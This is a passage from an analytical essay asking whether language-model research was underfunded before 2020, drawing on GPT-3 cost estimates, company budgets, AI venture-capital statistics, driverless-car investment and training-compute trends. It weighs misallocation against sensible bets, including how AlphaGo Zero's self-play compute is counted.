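| BERT-Large | Google | October 2018 | 2.8 × 10^20 | No estimate |
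| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10^21 | $4,000 |
| T5-11B | Google | October 2019 | 3.3 × 10^22 | $80,000 |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 1.1 × 10^23 | $200,000 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million |

The two missing costs, for BERT-Large and GPT-1, were small. Voronoi's *The Training Costs of AI Models Over Time* lists BERT-Large at $3,288. Its figure for GPT-3 is $4.3 million, about twice Epoch AI's, so the two lists aren't directly comparable. GPT-1 needed so little computation that even a single chip running at 1 teraFLOP/s would have trained it in 5,000 hours, which would cost $7,500 at $1.50 an hour.

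The $4,000 for GPT-2 looks surprisingly low. Applying the first GPT-3 calculation to GPT-2, with the same chip speed and price, gives about 19,000 chip-hours and $28,000. By either estimate, training GPT-2 cost less than employing one engineer for a year. The Google figures are also uncertain, because Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and does not sell them. Cottier and colleagues therefore had to estimate what each chip cost to make, which they put at about $5,000. They warn that a cost based on TPUs could be wrong by a factor of five. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* points out that Google may pay little for each hour on a TPU, but it first had to pay for developing several generations of them.

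Compute is a better basis for comparison than cost, because it doesn't depend on anyone's price for chips. By that measure, GPT-2 was not an unusually large project, even for 2016. In September of that year, Google published a neural translation system, GNMT, which went into Google Translate. Training it took about 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, or 3.5 times as much as GPT-2 more than two years later. Chips were worse in 2016, and GNMT's estimated cost was $200,000, fifty times the figure for GPT-2. The compute totals are also estimates, and a few-fold error could reverse the order. Either way, Google was willing to spend on this scale on a language network before the transformer existed.

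Google had a clear reason to pay for GNMT. Translate already had a huge number of users, and the new system improved it immediately by making fewer mistakes. There was no such product for GPT-2 to improve. The comparison therefore rules out one explanation for GPT-2's late arrival, that nobody could pay for the computing. It is not evidence that managers at Google had considered a general text predictor and misjudged its value.

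Meena is stronger evidence of misallocation. Google presented this chatbot in January 2020, four months before GPT-3, and training it took 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a little over a third of GPT-3's total. Meena had only 2.6 billion parameters, so at six operations per parameter per token it must have processed about 7 trillion tokens. GPT-3 had 67 times as many parameters and processed 300 billion tokens. Google was thus already funding a run of this size when Kaplan and colleagues were advising developers to use additional compute mostly for larger models. To turn Meena into GPT-3, Google would have needed a different plan for using its compute as well as a bigger budget.

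OpenAI published OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, in December 2019. Epoch AI estimates that training it cost $4 million, twice as much as GPT-3, even though it used only about a fifth of the compute, because the price per operation was much higher. DeepMind spent an estimated $600,000 in 2017 on AlphaGo Zero, which played Go. So at least two laboratories were already paying for expensive single runs before 2020, but for systems that played games. Games have scores, so a laboratory could show beyond dispute that its program had beaten the best human players, which it could not do with a language model.

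### Company budgets at the time

The annual reports of the four largest American internet and software companies show how small these sums were. The figures below are in billions of dollars for 2019, except Microsoft's, which cover the year to June 2019.

| Company | Research and development | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 26.0 | 23.5 |
| Microsoft | 16.9 | 13.9 |
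| Amazon | 35.9 | 16.9 |
| Facebook | 13.6 | 15.1 |

Alphabet's research budget came to about $71 million a day. The whole GPT-3 project would have used three hours of that budget if it cost $9 million, or sixteen hours at the pessimistic estimate of $48 million. The researcher Andy Jones pointed to the same contrast in 2020, when he argued that GPT-3 had revealed an overhang.

The comparison exaggerates how much money was free for such a project. Most of what a software company reports as research and development is the pay of engineers who maintain and improve its existing products. Amazon's equivalent line, "technology and content", also includes the cost of running its computing infrastructure. Capital spending covers offices as well as data centres, and at Amazon it also covers warehouses. The manager of a research group could not draw on these totals and had to compete with colleagues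 for far fewer chips than the money could have bought.

DeepMind's accounts give a better idea of total spending on AI research, since the company did little else. It reported a loss of £470 million for 2018 and £477 million for 2019, or roughly $600 million a year. Its costs were higher than its losses because it also had revenue, mostly from other parts of Alphabet. In 2019 Alphabet wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. At $9 million, the whole GPT-3 project would have added 1.5% to one year's loss. Alphabet was willing to lose far more than that on AI research with no early prospect of profit, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such research was generally very short of money.

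OpenAI, by contrast, would have struggled to pay for a project on the scale of GPT-3 in 2017. It began as a non-profit, so its tax returns are public, and the return for that year shows $7.9 million spent on cloud computing, about a quarter of everything it spent. The project would have taken most or all of that computing budget, and on the pessimistic estimate it would have cost more than OpenAI's total spending for the year. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. The non-profit's later returns no longer give a full picture of OpenAI's spending, but OpenAI could almost certainly afford GPT-3 by then.

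OpenAI therefore became able to afford a training run like GPT-3's between 2017 and 2019, while Google could afford one throughout. If OpenAI had wanted to train GPT-3 in 2017, lack of money would have been a real obstacle, and a donor with $50 million could have removed it. This is the best evidence in the accounts that too little money reached the people who would have used it for language models, but it is weak because the transformer was only a few months old by the end of 2017 and OpenAI had not yet trained even GPT-1.

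Spending has grown enormously since then. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic, a laboratory founded by former OpenAI staff, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, $9 million lasts about two hours. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion and that less than a third of it went on running models for customers, so serving customers doesn't explain most of the increase. Anthropic in 2026 had paying customers and seven more years of results to go on, so its budget doesn't show what a careful investor should have spent in 2019.

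### Affordable runs and good bets

Large companies such as Alphabet could easily have afforded GPT-3 whether it cost $2 million or $48 million. The choice of estimate matters much more for judging whether the run was worth the risk.

If we again assume that success would be worth $1 billion to society and $100 million to the funder, the minimum chance of success needed to justify the cost is different for each estimate.

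| Estimate of GPT-3's cost | Amount | Chance the funder needs | Chance society needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, owned chips | $2 million | 2% | 0.2% |
| Final run, cloud price | $4.7 million | 4.7% | 0.47% |
| Whole project, with staff | $9 million | 9% | 0.9% |
| Pessimistic total | $48 million | 48% | 4.8% |

A company that gave the project a 5% chance of success should have accepted it on either of the first two cost estimates and refused it on the other two. The whole-project estimate is the fairest of the four for a company starting from nothing, because the final run depends on the experiments before it. Quoting only the cost of the final run understates the spending required several times over, which makes the project look easier to justify than it was.

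Smaller steps were easier to justify. A model with ten times the compute of GPT-2 would have cost between $40,000 and $280,000 for its final run, which is less than one researcher's yearly pay on the assumptions above. At that price, the funder needs only about a 0.3% chance of success, and even a sceptic would have found it hard to defend a lower estimate after seeing GPT-2. Google took a step of about this size with T5-11B, which used 17 times the compute of GPT-2 and came out eight months later. The cost estimates therefore make the strongest case for a kind of spending that companies did undertake.

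Falling compute prices also gave companies a financial reason to wait. Going by list prices and maximum speeds, the V100 delivered about 3.3 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the P100, the Nvidia chip that came out two years before it, so hardware for training a model of GPT-3's size would have cost roughly three times as much with P100s. Prices kept falling after 2020. Epoch AI estimates that OPT-175B cost $700,000, although it took more compute than GPT-3, so the cost per operation had dropped by about three quarters in two years. A company that expected no lasting advantage from being first could save most of the money by letting someone else go ahead. Whether that was wise depended on how long the leader would keep its lead and how much revenue it could earn in the meantime, neither of which is included in estimates of training costs.

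## Investment statistics before 2020

By 2019, investors were putting tens of billions of dollars a year into companies that developed AI or relied on it, and large technology firms were spending billions more on their own systems. GPT-3 cost too little to change these totals after rounding. Commercial AI was therefore not short of money, but investors mostly funded driverless cars, medicine, surveillance and business software, and the large firms spent mostly on products they already had. The statistics are rough, because there is no agreed definition of an AI company.

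### Three sets of figures

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks venture capital, which is money invested in young, unlisted companies in return for shares. AI companies received less than $3 billion in venture capital in 2012 and nearly $75 billion in 2020, according to *A sharp increase in AI-related venture capitalist investments could transform global economies*, a summary of the OECD's 2021 study. Their share of the world's venture capital rose from about 3% in 2012 to 15% in 2016 and over 21% in 2020, according to ITIF's *AI start-ups attracted over 21 percent of world's venture capital in 2020* (2022).

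Stanford University publishes the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics about the field. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* shows funding for AI start-ups growing from $1.3 billion in 2010 to $40.4 billion in 2018, or more than 48% a year. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* gives figures of $23.0 billion for 2017, $36.6 billion for 2018 and $38.7 billion for 2019. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a third set of figures in *Tracking AI Investment* (2020).

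The three sources give very different totals for 2019.

| Source | What it counts | Total for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index, 2019 edition | Start-up funding until early November | $37.4 billion |
| AI Index, 2021 edition | Private investment in start-ups | $38.7 billion |
| CSET | Disclosed venture capital, private equity and acquisitions | Nearly $40 billion |
| AI Index, 2021 edition | Private investment, acquisitions, stock-market listings and minority stakes | $48.9 billion |
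| OECD study of 2021 | Venture capital, including estimates for missing data | About $62 billion |
| AI Index, 2019 edition | Start-up funding, acquisitions, listings and minority stakes | About $78 billion |
| CSET | Disclosed deals plus an estimate for undisclosed ones | Up to about $80 billion |

The OECD figure in the table follows from its 2020 total and its growth rate of 20% for that year.

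Some of the spread comes from acquisitions. When one company buys another for $5 billion, the money goes to the old shareholders, and the research budget may not change. VentureBeat's *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research, investment, and impact* (2019) reported that the 2019 edition of the AI Index counted $34 billion of acquisitions that year. The chart in the 2021 edition shows about $8.5 billion for the same year, and this revision accounts for most of the gap between the two editions' totals.

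The definition of an AI company matters as much. The OECD defines it as a private company that develops AI systems or sells products that rely significantly on them. CSET uses a similar definition and applies it by searching business descriptions in two commercial databases for keywords. *Privately Held AI Companies by Sector* (Mutis, 2020) describes the resulting list of 5,300 companies, which excludes Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft because their shares trade publicly and they do many other things.

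Both definitions include companies that do little AI research. Education was one of the AI Index's largest categories in 2020, at $4.1 billion, a figure raised by investments in a single Chinese online-teaching platform. The 2019 edition says that a start-up in its data might produce AI, merely use it, or have nothing to do with it. The totals therefore overstate the money available for developing AI by an unknown amount, although undisclosed deals bias them downward. The growth rates are also uncertain because data providers keep adding old deals. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* raised the figure for 2012 from under $3 billion to $8.3 billion.

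### The largest categories

The OECD's 2021 study breaks down venture capital from 2012–2020 by industry. A dash means the industry was not among the leading ones listed for that region.

| Industry | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility and driverless vehicles | 30% | 41% | – |
| Healthcare, drugs and biotechnology | 13% | – | 12% |
| Business processes and support | 11% | 7% | 19% |
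| IT infrastructure and hosting | 10% | 8% | 13% |
| Media, social platforms and marketing | 8% | 14% | 20% |
| Finance and insurance | 7% | – | 16% |
| Robots, sensors and IT hardware | – | 13% | – |

Mobility and driverless vehicle companies received $95 billion from 2012 to 2020, including $19 billion in 2020 alone. The 2012–2019 total of about $76 billion was more than 8,000 times the estimated $9 million cost of the whole GPT-3 project. American and Chinese companies received 98% of the vehicle investment.

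Much of this investment probably had little to do with developing driverless cars. The AI Index also ranks driverless vehicles first among its categories for January 2018 to October 2019, but with only $7.7 billion, or 9.9% of start-up funding. Its figure for 2020 is $4.5 billion, about a quarter of the OECD's. The OECD category includes "related mobility technologies", which could cover ride-hailing companies that use software to match drivers with passengers. PitchBook's *Emerging Tech Research Mobility Tech Executive Summary* (2019) counts $173.9 billion of venture capital for mobility technology since 2009 and connects it with the rise of Uber and Lyft.

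The AI Index ranked drug discovery and cancer treatment second for AI investment in 2018–2019, with $4.7 billion. According to the OECD, investment in healthcare AI grew from less than $1 billion in 2014 (*AI growth and governance*, 2021) to $6 billion in 2019. It then doubled in 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

Face recognition also drew $4.7 billion in the AI Index data. CSET uses a wider category, security and biometrics. Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape* reports that disclosed investment in this category from 2015 to 2019 totaled $6.1 billion in the United States and $5.6 billion in China, or 7% of American AI investment and 13% of Chinese AI investment. The Chinese state was among the buyers of surveillance technology, so investors there could identify a customer.

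Business software is harder to measure because it appears under several headings. Business processes and support made up 11% of the OECD's total for 2020. Mutis found that 49% of the American AI companies with a known industry code were software publishers, though only half of the companies had a code.

### Money for general-purpose language models

None of these breakdowns has a category for general-purpose language models, so their share has to be estimated separately, for example from the number of companies funded. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), quoting a later AI Index, reports that 21 generative AI companies received funding in 2019. About 1,200 AI companies of all kinds received their first funding that year. Generative AI covers images and other content as well as text, so only some of the 21 could have been working on language.

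Microsoft made by far the largest known investment. On 22 July 2019, Microsoft (2019) announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and that the two would build computing systems together. This equals 2.6% of the AI Index's $38.7 billion for 2019, but the share for language models that year was lower, because the money was for several years of work and OpenAI was also doing research on robotics and games.

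Spending on large general-purpose language models can also be estimated from staff and computing costs. A generous guess is that 300 people worldwide worked on them full-time in 2019. At $330,000 each, the pay assumed earlier for GPT-3's contributors, they would have cost about $100 million. Doubling this to allow for computing gives $200 million, or roughly 0.5% of the AI Index total. The true number of people would have to be several times higher for the share to come near that of driverless cars.

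Investors did fund narrower language products. Between July 2018 and July 2019, 4.7% of the funded American start-ups in the AI Index worked on text analytics and 3.9% on chatbots. If these start-ups raised average amounts, they received about $1.7 billion in total. A company that sorted customer complaints or answered questions about bank accounts could tell investors who would pay for its product.

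The general approach remained a small category of investment even after GPT-3. According to the later OECD report, generative AI companies raised $2.8 billion in 2022, about 2% of venture capital for AI, and $15.3 billion in 2023, about 12%. These figures may be too low, because the same report classifies model developers such as Anthropic as IT infrastructure.

### Spending inside technology companies

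Venture capital data miss the largest investors in AI. McKinsey Global Institute estimated total AI investment in 2016 at $26–39 billion, most of it research and development inside companies such as Amazon, Baidu and Google. Constellation Research's *McKinsey’s State Of Machine Learning And AI, 2017* (2017) reports that technology giants spent $20–30 billion of this, a tenth of it on acquisitions. That leaves $18–27 billion of internal spending in 2016, about two to three times the $10 billion that Christiano guessed for worldwide AI research and development in 2021. McKinsey also counted the cost of deploying AI in products, which may explain much of the difference.

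Much of the internal work went into choosing which advertisements, search results, posts and films to show people. These systems earned money immediately. Google took in about $135 billion from advertising in 2019 and Facebook about $70 billion, so a change that raised advertising revenue by 1% was worth about $1.35 billion a year to Google and $700 million to Facebook. An engineer could test such a change on a random sample of users and measure its effect within weeks. Netflix estimated that better search results saved it $1 billion a year by preventing cancelled subscriptions, according to Constellation Research's summary. Not every improvement in such systems came from AI. Still, managers had good reason to assign researchers and chips to measured gains of this size rather than to an untested language model.

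PitchBook's *Emerging Tech Report* values the AI companies that venture investors sold or listed on stock markets in 2020 at $49.6 billion, nearly as much as they invested that year. Investors had usually bought their shares years earlier, when annual investment was much smaller, so this suggests they earned good returns. The figure somewhat overstates those returns, because it leaves out companies that failed and 2020 was a strong year for technology shares.

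### Returns on driverless cars

Driverless cars, the largest category, gave much poorer returns. Ford committed $1 billion over five years to the start-up Argo AI in February 2017. In July 2019 Volkswagen agreed to contribute $2.6 billion, including $1 billion in cash and its self-driving unit, valued at $1.6 billion. The deal closed in June 2020. Quartz's *Ford and Volkswagen hit reverse gear on self-driving cars* gives these figures and a valuation for Argo of $7.5 billion in July 2020. Argo closed in October 2022, after raising $3.6 billion according to SiliconANGLE's *Ford- and VW-backed self-driving car startup Argo AI shutting down* (2022). Ford wrote down its stake by $2.7 billion, although part of this loss reversed an earlier paper gain.

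Ford said it stopped because the problem had turned out to be too hard. Naughton and Raymunt (2022), in *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*, quote its technology chief, Doug Field, as saying that a robotaxi for dense cities was harder than putting a man on the moon. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that by one estimate companies had invested more than $100 billion in cars that drive themselves within a defined area, and that none had a profitable business at scale (Covering Companies, *Ford moves ahead with aggressive electric vehicle goals*, 2022). Farley was defending a decision to stop, so he had a reason to choose a high number.

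Toyota, the parts maker Denso and a SoftBank fund invested $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit in April 2019, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Uber gave up the unit in December 2020, transferring it to a rival, Aurora, and investing $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, has done much better. By late 2026 its cars were giving roughly half a million driverless rides a week. In Waymo's own analyses, they have had far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But in May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles to update their software, after some had hit gates, chains and similar barriers.

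At an assumed $20 per ride, half a million rides a week bring in about $520 million a year before running costs, or roughly 0.5% of Farley's $100 billion. Waymo's success shows that investors were right to think the technology possible, but they expected it much sooner, and many backed companies that never made it work, such as Argo and Uber's unit.

### Misallocation or sensible bets

The commercial figures offer little support for the claim that AI as a whole was underfunded. Start-up funding grew by nearly half each year until 2018, and the largest companies were spending tens of billions of dollars of their own. Public research received much less. The 2019 AI Index reports that the American government's civilian agencies expected to spend $973 million on AI in fiscal year 2020, half of it through the National Science Foundation. An outside analysis of the defence budget identified about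 $4 billion more. Even if all the venture capital figures are correct, governments may still have funded too little basic research.

But a larger total would have done little for language models. If they received 0.5% of the money, another billion dollars split the same way would have added $5 million, about half the cost of the GPT-3 project. This looks more like misallocation than a general shortage of money.

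In hindsight that reading is clearly correct, but driverless cars did not use up money that language models needed. Language models needed so little that investors could have paid for both. The AI Index counted 15,798 investments in AI start-ups between 2014 and November 2019, averaging about $8.6 million, so one more investment of average size would nearly have covered the GPT-3 project. Driverless cars may have competed with language models for people, since Argo alone employed more than 2,000, but the investment data can't show how many of them would have been useful for training language models.

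The obvious defence of investors is that they couldn't know which line of work would make money, so they spread their investments widely. The AI Index found funded start-ups in 36 sectors, and even driverless vehicles took less than a tenth of the total. Transport is also a huge market. If success in driverless vehicles was worth $1 trillion, spending $100 billion made sense at any chance of success above 10%. Investors in 2017 could reasonably have believed the chance was that high, whereas in experiments Baidu published that year, language had the lowest returns to scale of the four fields measured.

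This defence explains the investment in driverless cars better than the lack of investment in language models, because investors who spread their bets should be especially willing to make cheap ones with very large possible payoffs. Investors also spread their risk less than the number of companies suggests. Ten independent projects with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, but if all ten depend on the same technical advance, the chance stays at 10%. Driverless-car companies were somewhere between these cases. They tried different methods, and Waymo succeeded while Argo shut down, but they all faced the difficulty of driving in busy cities.

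Venture investors also had a practical reason to avoid general-purpose language models. OpenAI, the laboratory keenest on training them, did not want to sell a product. When it announced Microsoft's investment, OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed a lot of capital for computing power and that building a product was the most obvious way to pay for it. It decided against this because it would have had to change its focus, and planned to license some of its technology instead. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and preferred partner for selling that technology, so it could expect some of its money back as payments for computing even if the research disappointed. A venture fund had no cloud business, so it needed more confidence in language models than Microsoft did to make the same investment.

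## Records of training compute before 2020

Records of training compute are the strongest evidence against the claim that AI was underfunded. From 2012 to 2017, the largest published training runs grew about tenfold a year, mainly because companies kept using more chips, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of money. But the 2012 runs were so small that later runs could have grown this fast for years and still been smaller than the evidence justified. Estimates for one of the largest runs also differ by a factor of several hundred, so the apparent trend just before 2020 depends on which estimate is used.

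### From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

In May 2018, OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems. AlexNet, the image classifier that made neural networks popular in 2012, was trained on two gaming graphics cards for five or six days. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind published in October 2017, took about 300,000 times as much computation. That is 18 doublings in five years, or one every 3.4 months.

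Where a paper described its network fully, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they worked from the number of chips and the training time, usually assuming that graphics chips had run at a third of their maximum speed. For AlexNet the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Amodei and Hernandez aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. Because the range is so large, errors of that size hardly affect the doubling time, which would still be about four months if the estimates at both ends were wrong by a factor of three in opposite directions.

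Faster chips explain only part of the increase. By OpenAI's figures, the large runs of 2014–2016 used about a hundred times as much compute as those of 2012–2014, on GPUs that were about five times faster. The rest came from using more GPUs and running them longer.

OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest training runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and that each run cost much less because the chips could be reused. It expected that training compute could keep growing for several more years if companies saw a reason to pay for it. Companies were using most of their neural-network computing to run finished models and could move chips to training. The world was also spending $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, of which a $5 million cluster was 0.0005%. These figures, which were public in 2018, made continued growth plausible and also implied that companies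 could already have used much more compute for training.

An addendum from November 2019 extended the series back to 1959. Until about 2012, training compute doubled roughly every two years. Chips improved at close to the same rate, so the budget for a single training run probably changed little in half a century. The "AI winters", when funding for the field collapsed, barely affected the trend.

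### Larger samples

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compiled training compute estimates for 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute, then repeated the fit 1,000 times on resampled data, multiplying each estimate by a random number between a half and two. Compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and every six months afterwards. The 31 systems in their data from the years OpenAI had studied gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's result was not due to its small sample.

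Sevilla and colleagues also saw a separate group of very large training runs, beginning with DeepMind's first AlphaGo in late 2015. These runs used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time, and the researchers attributed them to the bigger budgets of large corporations. They picked the group by eye, then found a numerical threshold that reproduced their choice. They warned that the data allow other interpretations.

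In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates. It looked at notable models (those that were highly cited, widely used, historically important or the best on a recognised test) and, separately, at models that were among the ten largest when they came out.

| Analysis | Systems | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Well-known large runs | 2012–2017 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
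| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 4.3 times | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale | 2015–2022 | 2.3 times | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1 times | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest | 2010–2024 | 5.3 times | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest | 2010–June 2020 | 6.9 times | 4.3 months |

The last two analyses share data, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. Epoch AI's *AI Models* database began as the dataset Sevilla and colleagues collected for their paper.

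Most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending rather than faster chips. Epoch AI found that, for the largest models from 2018 onwards, each year chips became 1.41 times faster, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training took 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 27% of the growth, and more chips and longer runs for the other 73%. Most of these models date from after 2020, but OpenAI's figures for 2012–2016 imply a similar split, with about a third of the growth coming from faster chips.

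### An apparent stall after 2017

Training compute can't keep growing tenfold a year when that growth depends so heavily on spending. If chips did not improve, a $5 million cluster that grew tenfold each year would cost $5 billion after three years. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published two essays on the implications.

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) expected economic barriers to halt the growth in training compute within about ten years, but he thought even a short period of growth could matter a great deal. One milestone he used was the computation a human brain performs in 18 years of childhood. He found that the largest training runs had already passed the lowest estimates of this and would pass the middle estimates within three and a half years.

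Ben Garfinkel was more sceptical in AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, noting that OpenAI's data cover only the projects with the most resources. The trend is important if progress depends on what the richest team can do, but it implies relatively little if progress depends on the computing power that a typical talented researcher can use. A reply, *On AI and Compute*, attributed much of his pessimism to his expectation that the trend would soon end.

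Garfinkel's distinction matters here because the compute used in the largest runs can grow quickly while most researchers lack chips. Sevilla and colleagues partly answer him with their finding that training compute for regular-scale systems also grew quickly. But they included only systems that had become milestones, so their data can't be used to tell how much compute an ordinary university group had.

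Three years after OpenAI's post, the growth seemed to have stopped. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, added later systems to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3 had used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov estimated that a run on the old trend line would need about 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion. The 100-fold estimate is, if anything, too low, because doubling every 3.4 months from October 2017 to April 2021 would have meant a more than 5,000-fold increase over AlphaGo Zero.

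A real stall would weaken the argument that AI research had enough funding, because companies would have stopped enlarging their biggest training runs while GPT-2 and the scaling laws were making larger language models look worthwhile.

### Two counts for one Go program

Lyzhov estimated AlphaGo Zero's training compute at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, but Epoch AI's current table lists 6.5 × 10^20, roughly 300 times less. The difference comes from the games the program played against itself.

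AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Before each move in a game against itself, it searched possible continuations by running 1,600 simulations, using its network to evaluate positions. It then adjusted the network to predict the results of these searches and the winners of the games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reported that training the final version took 29 million games and 3.1 million updates of the network, each using 2,048 positions.

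The network had 40 blocks of two layers, and each layer applied 256 filters across the 19 × 19 board, so evaluating one position took about 3.4 × 10^10 operations. Learning from a position takes about three times as many, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. The updates therefore needed

3.1 × 10^6 × 2,048 × 3 × 3.4 × 10^10 ≈ 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP

which is exactly Epoch AI's figure. If a game lasted about 200 moves, the self-play needed

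29 × 10^6 × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10^10 ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

or nearly 500 times as much. This is probably a little high, because the program resigned hopeless games early, but it is close enough to the totals that OpenAI and Lyzhov used to explain them.

Epoch AI seems to have narrowed its count of AlphaGo Zero's training compute to exclude the simulated games. In 2024 it treated AlphaGo Zero as an outlier large enough to distort the whole trend and noted that most of the system's compute had gone into simulating games. A March 2026 copy of its database at DataHub has a separate column for compute used to generate training data, which fits the narrower count. Epoch AI's cost estimate for AlphaGo Zero, $600,000, apparently still includes the games. At the price per operation implied by its estimate for Google's Meena, $600,000 would buy about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Sevilla and colleagues quote an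 outside estimate of $35 million, almost sixty times as much.

The two counts give very different histories.

| | Self-play included | Self-play left out |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | About 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Doubling time from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero | About 3.4 months | 5.8 months |
| Largest run before 2018 | AlphaGo Zero | GNMT, 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP |
| GPT-3 compared with that run | 1.5 times | 47 times |
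| Doublings of the record, 2018 to April 2021 | 0.6 | 5.6 |

If self-play runs are excluded, Lyzhov's stall disappears, but an earlier one appears. Google's translation system GNMT set the record in September 2016, and until September 2019 no run in Epoch AI's table exceeded it by more than about a third. The record then rose 36-fold in under nine months, ending with GPT-3.

Even this earlier plateau depends on a guess about how much compute GNMT used. OpenAI made almost the same estimate for GNMT in 2018. It knew the chip time for a research version. Google had trained the production version on 100 to 1,000 times as much data, but had gone through it once instead of ten times. That implied 10 to 100 times the compute, and OpenAI chose a factor of about 32. If the factor was 10, GNMT took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and the record rose fairly steadily from 2016 to 2019.

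The broader count is the right one for judging budgets, because DeepMind had to pay for the chips that played the games. OpenAI had no equivalent cost for GPT-3, because people had already written its training text. By the broader count, DeepMind used about as much computation on a Go program in 2017 as OpenAI used on GPT-3 in 2020. Money for a computation of that size was therefore already available in 2017, at least for a project that DeepMind's managers believed in.

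The narrower count is better for judging how large a network anyone could have trained. Separate games can run on separate chips, but chips training a single network must keep exchanging results, which was still difficult at large scale. DeepMind therefore could not simply have used its Go hardware to train a language model of GPT-3's size.

### Vision, language and games

Epoch AI's table also shows which fields had the largest runs. These are the biggest in each year, in FLOP.

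| Year | Vision | Language | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.2 × 10^21 (NASv3) | 6.6 × 10^21 (GNMT) | 1.9 × 10^21 (AlphaGo Lee) |
| 2017 | 8.4 × 10^20 (JFT) | 9.4 × 10^19 (MoE-Multi) | 6.5 × 10^20 (AlphaGo Zero, without self-play) |
| 2018 | 8.7 × 10^21 (ResNeXt-101) | 4.8 × 10^20 (Big Transformer) | 1.7 × 10^20 (IMPALA) |
| 2019 | 2.6 × 10^22 (Noisy Student) | 3.3 × 10^22 (T5-11B) | 1.1 × 10^23 (AlphaStar) |
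| 2020 | 4.3 × 10^21 (ViT-Huge) | 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | None listed |

The largest training runs of 2019 were for game-playing systems. Compared with that year's biggest language model, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used more than three times as much compute, and OpenAI Five used twice as much. Game-playing systems also led by a wide margin in 2017 if self-play is included. Estimates of AlphaStar's compute in the comments on Lyzhov's post range from 6 × 10^22 to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, mainly because readers interpreted DeepMind's descriptions of its agents and chips differently.

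Language models fell furthest behind in training compute in 2017 and 2018. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in June 2017 and trained it with 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, almost 900 times less than GNMT had used nine months earlier. The largest language run of 2018, a translation model from Facebook and Google, used 18 times less compute than Facebook's largest image classifier. Using less compute for language was defensible at the time, given Baidu's scaling measurements.

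Language models then caught up quickly. GPT-3 used about 650 times as much compute as that translation model from 21 months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024. Growth among the ten largest slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, though the slowdown could have begun at any time from April 2019 to December 2021. Epoch AI's interpretation is that language models started from a low base, gained popularity and slowed once they reached the size of the largest models in other fields.

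This timing is evidence of misallocation, but only for a short period. If language was neglected compared with vision and games, the neglect was worst for about two years and had ended by mid-2020. After GPT-3, no other field had larger training runs, so any further catch-up would have to be toward the amount worth spending on language.

The record relies mostly on academic publications, and companies had little reason to publish details of the systems that earned them money. Epoch AI's table has only one recommendation system from before 2020, a Facebook model trained with 4 × 10^18 FLOP, although choosing posts and advertisements was among the most valuable uses of AI at the time. The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide allows for threefold errors in its most reliable entries and 31-fold errors in its least reliable ones. The 18-fold gap between language and vision in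 2018 is larger than the errors in good estimates, but a threefold difference between two models could be estimation error.

### A possible overhang before 2018

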